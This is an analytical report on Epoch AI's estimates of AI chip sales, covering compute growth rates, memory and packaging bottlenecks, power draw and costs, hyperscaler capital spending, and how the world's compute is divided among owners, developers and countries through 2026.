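Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the January figure runs from 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, or doubling times of 8 to 6 months. The interval reflects only how far the quarterly totals scatter around the trend line, not errors in the sales estimates. If every quarter's total were 20% too high, the estimated growth rate would stay the same, but an error that changes over time, such as a wrong date for Google's switch to a faster TPU, would affect it.

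### Why the two published rates differ

Both analyses fitted quarterly sales, but over different periods. Refitting the late January data shows how much the choice of period affects the result.

| Data used | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All makers, January 2022 to September 2025 | 3.9× | 6.1 months |
| The same, plus the unfinished last quarter of 2025 | 3.4× | 6.8 months |
| Nvidia and Google only, January 2022 to September 2025 | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
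| All makers, January 2024 to September 2025 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |

The rate in the first row is higher than Epoch's 3.3 but within Epoch's interval. Epoch may have included the last quarter of 2025, for which the data had only 26 days of Nvidia's sales. Treating that quarter as complete lowers the rate to close to Epoch's figure.

Measuring growth from 2024 lowers the rate from 3.9 to 2.7 with the same data. Newer quarters and revisions lower it further to 2.5, so the starting date explains most of the difference between the two results.

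The longer period contains three different phases. Nvidia's sales, measured in H100e, hardly grew between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. Total sales then grew 5.9-fold between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the fourth quarter of 2023, in line with the "roughly 6×" that Epoch AI reports for 2023 and attributes to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth was much slower from 2024. An average of 3.3 doesn't describe any of these phases well, and extending it into the future means assuming that surges like the one in 2023 will keep happening.

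Incomplete coverage also inflates the January growth rate. The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so their earlier sales appear as sudden growth. Epoch thought the effect was probably minimal, but the Nvidia and Google row suggests it added about 0.4 to the annual growth factor. The October analysis avoids this problem by starting in 2024.

### When the stock and quarterly sales grow at the same rate

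The 9-month doubling time applies to new sales. The total stock of compute grows at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for several years. In this invented example, sales grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold each year after that.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0× | 7 | 7.0× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
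| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 153 | 2.6× |
| 6 | 234 | 2.5× | 388 | 2.5× |

After the surge, the stock of compute is still small compared with a year's sales, so it keeps growing faster than sales until the sixth year, when the two growth rates become equal.

According to Epoch AI, the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the compute sold that year was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. Fourth-quarter sales were about 2.3 times those of a year earlier. These growth rates correspond to doubling times of about 7.5, 8.5 and 10 months, respectively.

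### Whether growth has slowed further since 2024

Bogaart and colleagues report some evidence that growth has kept slowing since 2024, but they note that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. With about ten quarters of data, only a large change would be statistically significant, so the lack of significance is little evidence for or against a continued slowdown.

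Separating how much buyers spent from how much compute they got per dollar is a more informative test. Epoch AI has published quarterly data on both through the end of 2025, including the Trainium2 correction. Each figure below is a multiple of its value in the same quarter of 2024, with the B300 counted at its 8-bit speed, as in H100e.

| Quarter of 2025 | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute sold |
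|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1.9× | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| April to June | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.9× |
| July to September | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.9× |
| October to December | 1.6× | 1.5× | 2.3× |

Growth in compute fell sharply in the last quarter because compute per dollar grew more slowly, while spending grew as fast as in the two quarters before. Blackwell chips were already on sale in the last quarter of 2024, so the comparison with that quarter no longer captured the full jump from Hopper to Blackwell. This supports the explanation that the slowdown is a lull.

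The unit of measurement also lowers the growth figure, because the B300 costs more than the B200 but is no faster at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch's price-performance figures include the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, and on that basis growth in the last quarter was 2.8-fold instead of 2.3-fold.

The slowdown probably continued into 2026. Judging by their results, chipmakers sold about 11 million H100e in the first half of the year, twice as many as a year earlier. That estimate assumes Nvidia's customers got no more compute per dollar than in late 2025, which is reasonable because Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales before August. The fitted trend also suggests a slowdown. It is still 2.7 times a year when fitted only to data through the end of 2025, and growth of roughly 1.9 times a year over the next two quarters would be enough to lower it to 2.5.

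There is less reason to expect the slowdown to last. Nvidia's compute revenue grew by about 18% a quarter in the first half of 2026, a rate that nearly doubles revenue in a year, and Rubin was bringing in substantial revenue by October. Broadcom's fourth-quarter forecast, reported by Constellation Research, implies 30% more AI revenue than in the third quarter. If Rubin raises compute per dollar as Blackwell did, growth should pick up again in the data for late 2026 and 2027.

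### What limits the supply of chips

Buyers' budgets are not the only limit on growth, because the factories also have to make the chips. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of three components went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025:

- They used over 90% of advanced packaging capacity.
- They also used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured by value.
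- They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies.

Epoch concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks in 2025. Phones and PCs use most of the advanced dies, so AI chip companies can get more by outbidding other customers. But they already buy nearly all the packaging and HBM, so their output can grow only as fast as suppliers add capacity.

Epoch starts from the chips in the sales database and works out how many silicon wafers and how much packaging and memory they required. It then adds what Nvidia and AMD held in inventory and divides by world supply. Epoch estimates die supply from TSMC's revenue, HBM supply from Micron's market-size figures, and packaging capacity from outside analysts' figures. It also shifts the dates, because a factory makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

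Supply figures provide a rough check on the growth rate. Packaging capacity rose from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, or about 1.9 times. Micron estimates that the HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, also about 1.9 times. Compute sold grew 2.3 times between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, so each packaged wafer would have had to provide about 20% more compute, which is plausible because Blackwell was replacing Hopper.

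Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) broke the finding down by quarter in May. Packaging was the tightest component in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies took nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to between 80% and 85%. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and by the second half of the year the four companies were using nearly the entire supply. All three large makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch expected the shortage to continue through 2027.

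A memory shortage, combined with Nvidia's production of B300s, may be another reason H100e has grown more slowly since late 2025. Each B300 needs 50% more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than a B200 but provides the same 8-bit compute, so a given supply of HBM yields a third less 8-bit compute when Nvidia makes B300s instead of B200s.

Processor dies could be the next bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three components as in tight supply since 2023, so the 12% share doesn't mean TSMC had idle factories. Rubin needs TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process, and AI chips will use a growing share of that capacity. Getting more of it by outbidding phone makers becomes harder as fewer of their orders are left to displace.

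### Whether demand is growing faster than supply

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla argued that demand for AI output was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing only 3.4-fold. They concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun. Bogaart and colleagues note that articles in this series represent their authors' views rather than Epoch's.

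To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla imagined that all 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. These chips made up about 40% of the world's compute. In this scenario, each request produces 1,000 tokens of output and each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. Emberson and Sevilla calculated how long the arithmetic and memory transfers would take, then adjusted the results to match 111 real benchmark runs.

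| Input per request | World capacity (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

There are two kinds of evidence about demand. The first is the number of tokens AI companies process, which one estimate puts at 5 billion per second worldwide, growing about 10-fold a year. The second is a calculation of how many tokens software engineers might use. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it that heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

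These figures don't show that demand had already passed supply. The 5 billion tokens include input. Emberson and Sevilla assume eight input tokens for each output token when they convert Google's traffic, and the same conversion leaves about 570 million output tokens, or 3% of the 20 billion in the first row. The estimate for engineers assumes requests with 25,000 input tokens, so it should be compared with the 6 billion in the second row. Engineers would use between 3% and 67% of that capacity, though the top of the range assumes they always reach Apple's spending limit. If demand grew 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, engineers alone would use all of the capacity after between five months and three years.

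The weakest part of the argument is the comparison of growth rates. The supply figure is for one model of fixed size, while the demand figure covers tokens from all models, including small ones that need far less compute. If the average compute needed per token fell about threefold each year, 3.4-fold growth in capacity would meet 10-fold growth in tokens. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that they don't know the mix of models and that efficiency has improved very quickly. The supply rate is also uncertain, since Epoch later found that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

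Prices are better evidence of a shortage than token counts. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak times. Training and experiments also use these chips, so compute can be scarce even when inference needs only a small part of the total.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by December 2027. Dean expected 1.35-fold annual growth from better chips and 1.65-fold from producing more of them, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks.

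So far the stock has grown faster than Dean forecast. Epoch's total was already slightly above Dean's at the end of 2025. The stock had probably reached 32 million H100e by mid-2026, and Dean had forecast 40 million for the end of that year. Dean was right about the bottlenecks and initially expected packaging and HBM capacity to double each year, close to the 1.9-fold growth in 2025. Dean then lowered the rate to 1.65 because newer chips are harder to make.

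The table shows how much AI compute there would be at different growth rates, starting from 32 million H100e in mid-2026, with about 6 million sold in the second quarter.

| Annual growth in quarterly sales | Stock at the end of 2026 | Stock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 million | 68 million |
| 1.5× | 46 million | 84 million |
| 2× | 48 million | 101 million |
| 2.5× | 49 million | 119 million |
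| Dean's forecast | 40 million | 100 million |

The stock would pass Dean's figure for 2026 even if sales stopped growing. For it to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, quarterly sales have to keep doubling every year, which is about as fast as they grew in the first half of 2026 and slower than the trend since 2024. The forecast therefore looks achievable, though the memory shortage is one of the main threats to it.

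The projections count chips sold, while Dean forecast available compute. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, only about 84 million H100e would be running at the end of 2027 if sales double each year, or about 95 million if they grow 2.5-fold annually.

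## What the chips cost and how much power they draw

Epoch AI estimates power draw by multiplying the number of each type of chip sold by its thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most electricity the chip can draw continuously. At launch, the total for all chips was over 10 gigawatts.

As a rough check, 15 million H100s at 700 watts each would draw 10.5 gigawatts, which is nearly the same answer. The match is partly luck, because most older chips draw more than 700 watts per H100e and most newer ones draw less.

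### Watts per H100e

| Chip | Design power (watts) | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 400 | 0.15 | 2,700 |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 0.32 | 1,270 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 | 0.66 | 760 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 alone, 1,200 in a GB200 system | 2.3 or 2.5 | 440 or 475 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 | 0.93 | 410 |
| Google TPU v7 | under 1,090 | 2.3 | under 470 |

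The power ratings come from the late January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data, except those for the B200 and the v7. Google gives no rating for a single v7, but says a full system of 9,216 chips needs nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1,090 watts per chip. That includes the equipment around the chips, so a v7 alone must draw less, perhaps 700 watts.

The B300 reverses the trend. Nvidia rates it at up to 1,400 watts in a GB300 system, or about 550 watts per H100e. The H100e measure doesn't count the B300's extra memory or faster 4-bit arithmetic.

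The sales data show a shift toward chips that draw less power per H100e. Chips sold up to September 2024 total 4.11 gigawatts and 4.98 million H100e, or about 825 watts per H100e. For the whole stock to reach 10 gigawatts at 15 million H100e, the chips sold after that must have averaged about 590 watts per H100e.

The launch power figure has two errors involving Amazon's chips. Epoch overcounted Trainium2 chips by up to 1.1 million, which added as much as 0.55 gigawatts. The January table also lists zero watts for a million older Trainium and Inferentia chips. If those draw 200 watts each, the omission offsets 0.2 gigawatts of that excess.

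### Why a data center needs more power than its chips

Chips need other equipment around them, and all of it gives off heat that the building has to remove. Epoch AI estimates the extra power in three steps, based mostly on Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load. For one 1,200-watt B200, the steps are:

1. Add the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and the links between chips. 1,200 × 1.53 = about 1,840 watts.
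2. Add equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. 1,840 × 1.14 = about 2,090 watts.
3. Add cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. 2,090 × 1.4 = about 2,930 watts.

The data center therefore needs 2.44 times as much power as its chips, which receive about 41% of the total. The database's notes put the ratio at "roughly twice".

Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's New Carlisle campus, about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100e, suggest a slightly lower multiplier. They work out to 1,570 watts per H100e, or 2.1 times what Trainium2 chips draw by themselves. If Epoch calculated the number of chips from the site's power capacity, though, the agreement between the multipliers is partly a result of that calculation.

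Actual consumption can be well below these maximums. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and chips between jobs do very little. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes server loads in AI data centers repeatedly swinging by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Operators still need enough power for the peaks, so the maximum is the right figure for planning a grid connection, while estimating an electricity bill requires the average.

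Data centers may draw much less power than they would with every chip running at its maximum. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fifth of the 10 gigawatts of chips are still waiting for installation, and the rest average 60% of their maximum. The chips would draw 4.8 gigawatts, and the data centers would draw about 12 gigawatts with the full overhead, compared with 24 gigawatts if every chip were running at its maximum.

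### The comparison with New York City

At launch, Epoch AI compared the 10 gigawatts with New York City's average power consumption, which is about half as much. The comparison uses the chips' maximum draw but the city's average. It also leaves out servers and cooling but includes chips that buyers had not yet switched on. With the full overhead, the data centers' peak demand would be almost five times the city's average. In the invented example, their average consumption would be a little over twice the city's.

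The Decoder shortened the comparison to "roughly twice what New York City consumes", without mentioning averages or overheads. A reader could easily mistake this for a measurement of all the electricity AI data centers use.

On 16 January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at peak, using a multiplier of 2.5 to include overhead. Peak demand is about 31 gigawatts in New York State and 19 in the Netherlands. The estimate predates the Trainium2 correction, which would lower it by about 1.4 gigawatts.

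For mid-2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives only a rough figure of "tens of gigawatts" worldwide for AI compute, which it compares to New York State's peak demand. The chips sold by then would probably need more than that peak. Buyers added about 11 million H100e in the first half of the year, which at 550 watts each and the same multiplier would need another 15 gigawatts, for a total of about 44. Some of those chips would not have been running yet, so the power in use would be closer to New York's peak.

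### What buyers spend on chips

The database's cost figures cover only what buyers pay for the chips, not the rest of the server, the network, the building or its power supply. For Nvidia, the dollar total is more reliable than the chip count. The count is Nvidia's revenue divided by the chip price, so a wrong price makes the count wrong, but multiplying the count by that same price still gives the correct revenue.

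The January version of the data didn't quite do this. It valued every H100 at $25,000, although its count for 2024 assumed an average of about $28,200. As a result, it put spending on H100s and H200s that year at $67 billion instead of $75 billion. A later analysis by Epoch AI uses a different H100 price for each year. Its figures, in constant 2025 dollars, add up as follows:

| Period | Spending on AI chips |
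|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion |
| 2024 | $120 billion |
| 2025 | $196 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $51 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $60 billion |

The launch announcement's "tens of billions of dollars per quarter" therefore meant about $50 billion in the latest quarter it covered.

By late 2026, quarterly spending had roughly doubled to $100 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue for August to October was about $86 billion, or $84 billion without software and cloud services. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue had grown 221% in a year to $16.7 billion. TPUs probably brought in about $9.5 billion of that. The other makers add about $7 billion if their sales stayed at the level of late 2025. The $100 billion total could be somewhat too high, because Nvidia's compute revenue includes a growing amount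 from products other than GPUs.

Spending on Nvidia chips can also be used to estimate how much power they will need. Epoch AI finds that watts per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. At Epoch's midpoint prices, an A100 draws 33 watts per $1,000 and a B200 in a GB200 system draws 32. This relationship doesn't hold for custom chips. A Trainium2 draws 125 watts per $1,000 because Amazon pays so little for it.

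### Dollars per H100e

Dividing each chip's price by its 8-bit speed relative to the H100 gives the cost of one H100e:

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2025 | $25,600 | 1.00 | $25,600 |
| B300 in a GB300 system | $43,200 | 2.53 | $17,100 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |

A dollar spent on GB300s buys about 1.5 times as much 8-bit compute as a dollar spent on H100s. Epoch estimates that it buys 2.3 times as much when 4-bit arithmetic is included.

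The custom chips appear to cost about a third as much as the GB300, but the comparison uses two different kinds of price. Nvidia's price is what a customer pays, including a gross margin of around 75%. The TPU and Trainium prices are what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, whose margins are lower. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably around 60%, and Epoch AI cites reports that Amazon's design partners, Marvell and Alchip, make much less on Trainium than Broadcom does on TPUs.

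Margins account for most of the price difference between Nvidia's and Google's chips. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e in a GB200 system. Google's v7 costs about $5,000 to make, or $2,200 per H100e, so it is only about 15% cheaper to produce for the same 8-bit speed.

Google's and Amazon's own design costs are also missing. Nvidia's chip prices have to cover the cost of its engineers, while Google pays its TPU designers separately. If Google spent $3 billion a year on design (an invented figure) and bought 3 million chips, design would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip. If it bought 300,000, design would add $10,000, nearly doubling the cost of a v7. So custom chips are a good deal mainly for companies that need very large numbers of them.

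Outside customers don't get the supplier's price. Anthropic appears to be paying about $25,000 for each TPU v7 and its share of the rack, or $10,700 per H100e. HSBC estimates that a GB300 rack costs $3 million, which works out to $16,500 per H100e. The TPU's price advantage shrinks from more than threefold to about 1.5-fold when the comparison is between complete systems sold to outside buyers. Constellation Research reports that Broadcom was delivering large numbers of v7s to both Anthropic and Google by August 2026. Epoch plans to adjust its TPU prices to reflect what all buyers pay.

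Epoch AI estimates that the parts in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips cost $52 billion in 2025, while buyers paid roughly $180 billion for the chips. The difference covered the chip companies' other costs, such as design, and their profits.

### Chip spending and capital expenditure

The scale of these figures can be checked against the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), which is their spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. Chips are only one part of capex, so estimated chip spending should be well below the total.

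| Year | Chip spending, all buyers | Hyperscaler capex | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $120 billion | $241 billion | 50% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | $416 billion | 47% |
| 2026 | $400 billion, at the latest quarterly rate | $777 billion (expected) | 51% |

The capex figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Other totals for 2026 are lower. In July, FactSet (2026) expected the five largest companies to spend more than $690 billion in their 2026 fiscal years, and The Next Web (2026) reported a consensus of about $730 billion, up from $485 billion in January.

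Hyperscalers own about 70% of the world's AI compute. If they also accounted for 70% of chip spending, chips made up about a third of their capital expenditure in 2025.

Chips also appear to make up a third of the up-front cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that cost at $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site. At 2,930 watts per B200, the site would have enough power for about 340,000 chips, which would cost $12.7 billion at Epoch's midpoint price.

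Capex also pays for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary servers, so chips must make up more than a third of the part that goes to AI. But capex can exclude some of the computing power these companies use. For example, the measure Epoch AI uses to track their cash flow counts cash payments for property and equipment but not new finance leases, in which a company commits to paying for an asset over several years.

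Custom chips can be only a small part of a company's capital spending. Google spent about $7.25 billion on TPUs in 2024 and $12 billion in 2025, or 14% and 13% of its capex. The stable share is weak evidence for the 2025 estimate because Epoch based that estimate partly on Google's capex.

Comparing the estimate with capex can reveal a large error in total spending, but not a wrong price for Nvidia's chips. Assuming a lower price would raise both the estimated chip count and the estimated power draw without changing any figure in the capex table.

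## Dividing the total among owners, users and countries

In 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of who owns the world's AI compute, who uses it and where it is, with the sales total as the common reference point. Amazon owns the Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle and Anthropic runs its models on them, so the owner, user and location are all American. But Epoch notes that Oracle reportedly serves Chinese customers from data centers outside China, so those chips have an American owner, a Chinese user and a location in a third country.

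### How Epoch assigns chips to owners

The owners database, which Epoch launched on 6 April 2026, divides each maker's sales among buyers. Custom chips are the easiest to assign, because Google kept all its TPUs and Amazon kept all its Trainium chips through 2025. Epoch attributes Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD, it relies on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips sold in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%.

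Nvidia has many more customers, so Epoch AI works out the hyperscalers' purchases in four steps:

1. Find their combined share. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.
2. Divide that share using analysts' estimates. These put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or 21% of its data center revenue.
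3. Compare the result with capital expenditure. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex would have fallen in 2025, which seems unlikely during an AI building boom. Epoch raised the share to about 13%.
4. Allow for discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of the chips and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price and they pay 90%. Each dollar then buys them 95 ÷ 90 = 1.06 times as many chips as the average price implies.

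For example, Nvidia had sold about 13.2 million H100e outside China by the end of 2025, and Microsoft's 21% share of that is 2.8 million. The discount raises this to about 2.9 million, and AMD chips add 0.3 million to 0.4 million. The total is slightly below Epoch's own figure for Microsoft, which is just under 3.5 million.

Epoch bases its estimate for CoreWeave, the largest cloud company that specializes in AI chips, on the company's filings. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and it published its capacity every quarter in 2025. Epoch estimates from these figures that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. As a check, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

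About a quarter of Nvidia's compute remains in a category called "Other". Smaller cloud companies probably own most of it.

### The hyperscalers' share

The top US hyperscalers own over 60% of the world's AI compute in every version of Epoch's figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with around 5 million H100e. The table gives approximate holdings at the end of 2025.

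| Owner | H100e | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |

The first five add up to the 71% that Epoch AI gives for the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter gave lower figures for the same dates, about two thirds and about 60%, because double-counted Oracle chips had made the hyperscalers' share too small. Epoch removed those chips on 15 April 2026.

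| | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 68% | 71% |
| The same without Oracle | 63% | 66% |

"Over 60%" therefore fits the uncorrected data, whether or not Oracle is included, but 71% is the better figure for the end of 2025.

The data on owners stop there, but the sales estimates for the first half of 2026 allow a rough update. Buyers added about 11 million H100e in that period, two thirds of it in Nvidia chips. If the hyperscalers bought 53% of the Nvidia chips, as in the last quarter covered, they added about 7 million H100e across all chip types. That would give them about 21 million of the 32 million H100e sold by mid-2026, or two thirds. Google would have nearly 8 million, still about a quarter of the total.

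The update accounts for Anthropic's direct purchases of TPUs. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch converts to roughly 600,000 v7 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. These chips would equal about 1.4 million H100e, and Anthropic would own more compute than CoreWeave did at the end of 2025.

An error in a chipmaker's estimated sales also affects the estimated holdings of the companies that own its chips. If Google's TPUs provided 20% less compute than Epoch AI thinks, Google's holdings would fall from 5.0 million to 4.2 million H100e and its share from about 24% to 21%, but it would still be ahead of Microsoft. An error in Nvidia's total matters less for rankings because it changes the holdings of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in the same direction. For this reason, Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Owners* that overlapping intervals don't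 always mean the order of two companies is in doubt.

Dividing the total among buyers adds another source of error. Epoch had no analysts' estimates for most of 2025, so it extended the 2024 shares and adjusted them by a percentage point or two. If Amazon bought less from Nvidia than Epoch assumes and Google bought that much more, both companies' figures would be wrong, but the world total would be unaffected.

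### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI owns hardly any of the chips it uses, so the owners data can't show how much compute it has. It has published its capacity in gigawatts, though, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures as follows:

| End of | Power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 520 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 640 |
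| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 920 |

Power roughly tripled each year while compute roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the conversion:

1. Decide what the gigawatts measure. Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that they mean IT power, which covers servers and networking but not cooling. If they cover the whole building, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
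2. Work out which chips OpenAI added each year. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions matched Nvidia's sales outside China, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.
3. Find the IT power per chip. An H100's share of its server is 1,275 watts, and a further 14% for other equipment makes about 1,450. A B200 in a GB200 system needs about 2,090.
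4. Convert to H100e. One megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or about 480 B200s worth 1,210 H100e.

OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. That is enough power for about 0.9 million H100e if all the new chips were H100s, or about 1.6 million if all were B200s. Epoch's estimate implies an increase of 1.36 million H100e, with Blackwell chips drawing about 70% of the added power.

The 90% interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. Much of the lower part of that range comes from the chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling, in which case it had just over 1 million H100e.

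Epoch checks its power-based estimate of OpenAI's compute against OpenAI's reported spending. OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch estimates from rental prices that the company's spending rate at the end of the year would pay for about 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than the power method gives. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, nearly a third more than the power method. Epoch trusts the power method more because a year's spending doesn't show how much OpenAI was renting on the last day.

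This conversion uses only the mix of chip models, so an error in the total number of chips Nvidia sold doesn't affect it. An error in the mix has little effect. If Epoch undercounted Blackwell chips by 15%, as the comparison with Jensen Huang's figures suggests, the correction would add only about 20,000 H100e to OpenAI's total. An error in the sales total would have more effect on OpenAI's share of world compute, which is calculated by dividing by that total.

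### Estimates for the other developers

The database covers five American developers. DeepMind is Google's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100e used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | an assumed share of Google's chips |
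| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | a rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | an assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | the capacity of its data centers |

The documentation lists a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which accounts for a one-in-three chance that part of a new cluster was already running.

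Epoch AI calculates DeepMind's compute from what Google owns. Of Google's 5 million H100e, about 69% were probably installed, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief said about half of its machine learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch assumes that DeepMind used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, an average of 46%, which gives 1.58 million. Google hasn't published either of DeepMind's shares, so the estimate is partly a guess. The estimates put OpenAI ahead of DeepMind, but DeepMind could easily have at least as much compute.

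The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity appears inconsistent. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, which cost less to rent. OpenAI could also have misjudged its competitor's capacity, so Epoch gives Anthropic a wide uncertainty interval.

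The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in which chips count as used by the company. Anthropic's estimate includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's probably excludes the chips that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models. Including them might raise the estimate by up to 25%.

### Why use and ownership differ

A developer can use far more compute than it owns because cloud companies buy the chips and rent them out. At Epoch's price for a GB300, buying 1.74 million H100e would have cost OpenAI about $30 billion for the chips, not counting servers and buildings. Renting let it spread the cost over several years and pay partly with money it had not yet raised or earned.

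Labs inside large companies use only part of the compute their parent company owns. Google owns about three times as much compute as DeepMind uses, because Google also runs search and advertising and rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic.

Rental deals can also change the users' figures without changing who owns the chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100e. Epoch estimated that SpaceX's two Colossus sites had 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, so the deal left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI.

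Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30%, depending on how long chips take to install. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for purposes other than frontier development, such as recommending posts and advertisements or serving other cloud customers.

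The sales total affects some of these estimates much more than others. DeepMind's and Meta's start from the number of chips their parent companies own, so a wrong TPU price would change DeepMind's figure almost in proportion. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI start from power or known data centers, so they would hardly change. Their errors come mostly from misjudging what a power figure includes or when a building opened.

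### Locating chips with customs records

A chip's owner and its location can be in different countries, because an American company can put its data centers abroad. Epoch's imports database, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced on 27 October 2026, estimates each country's share from customs records and data on domestic production. The main result, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

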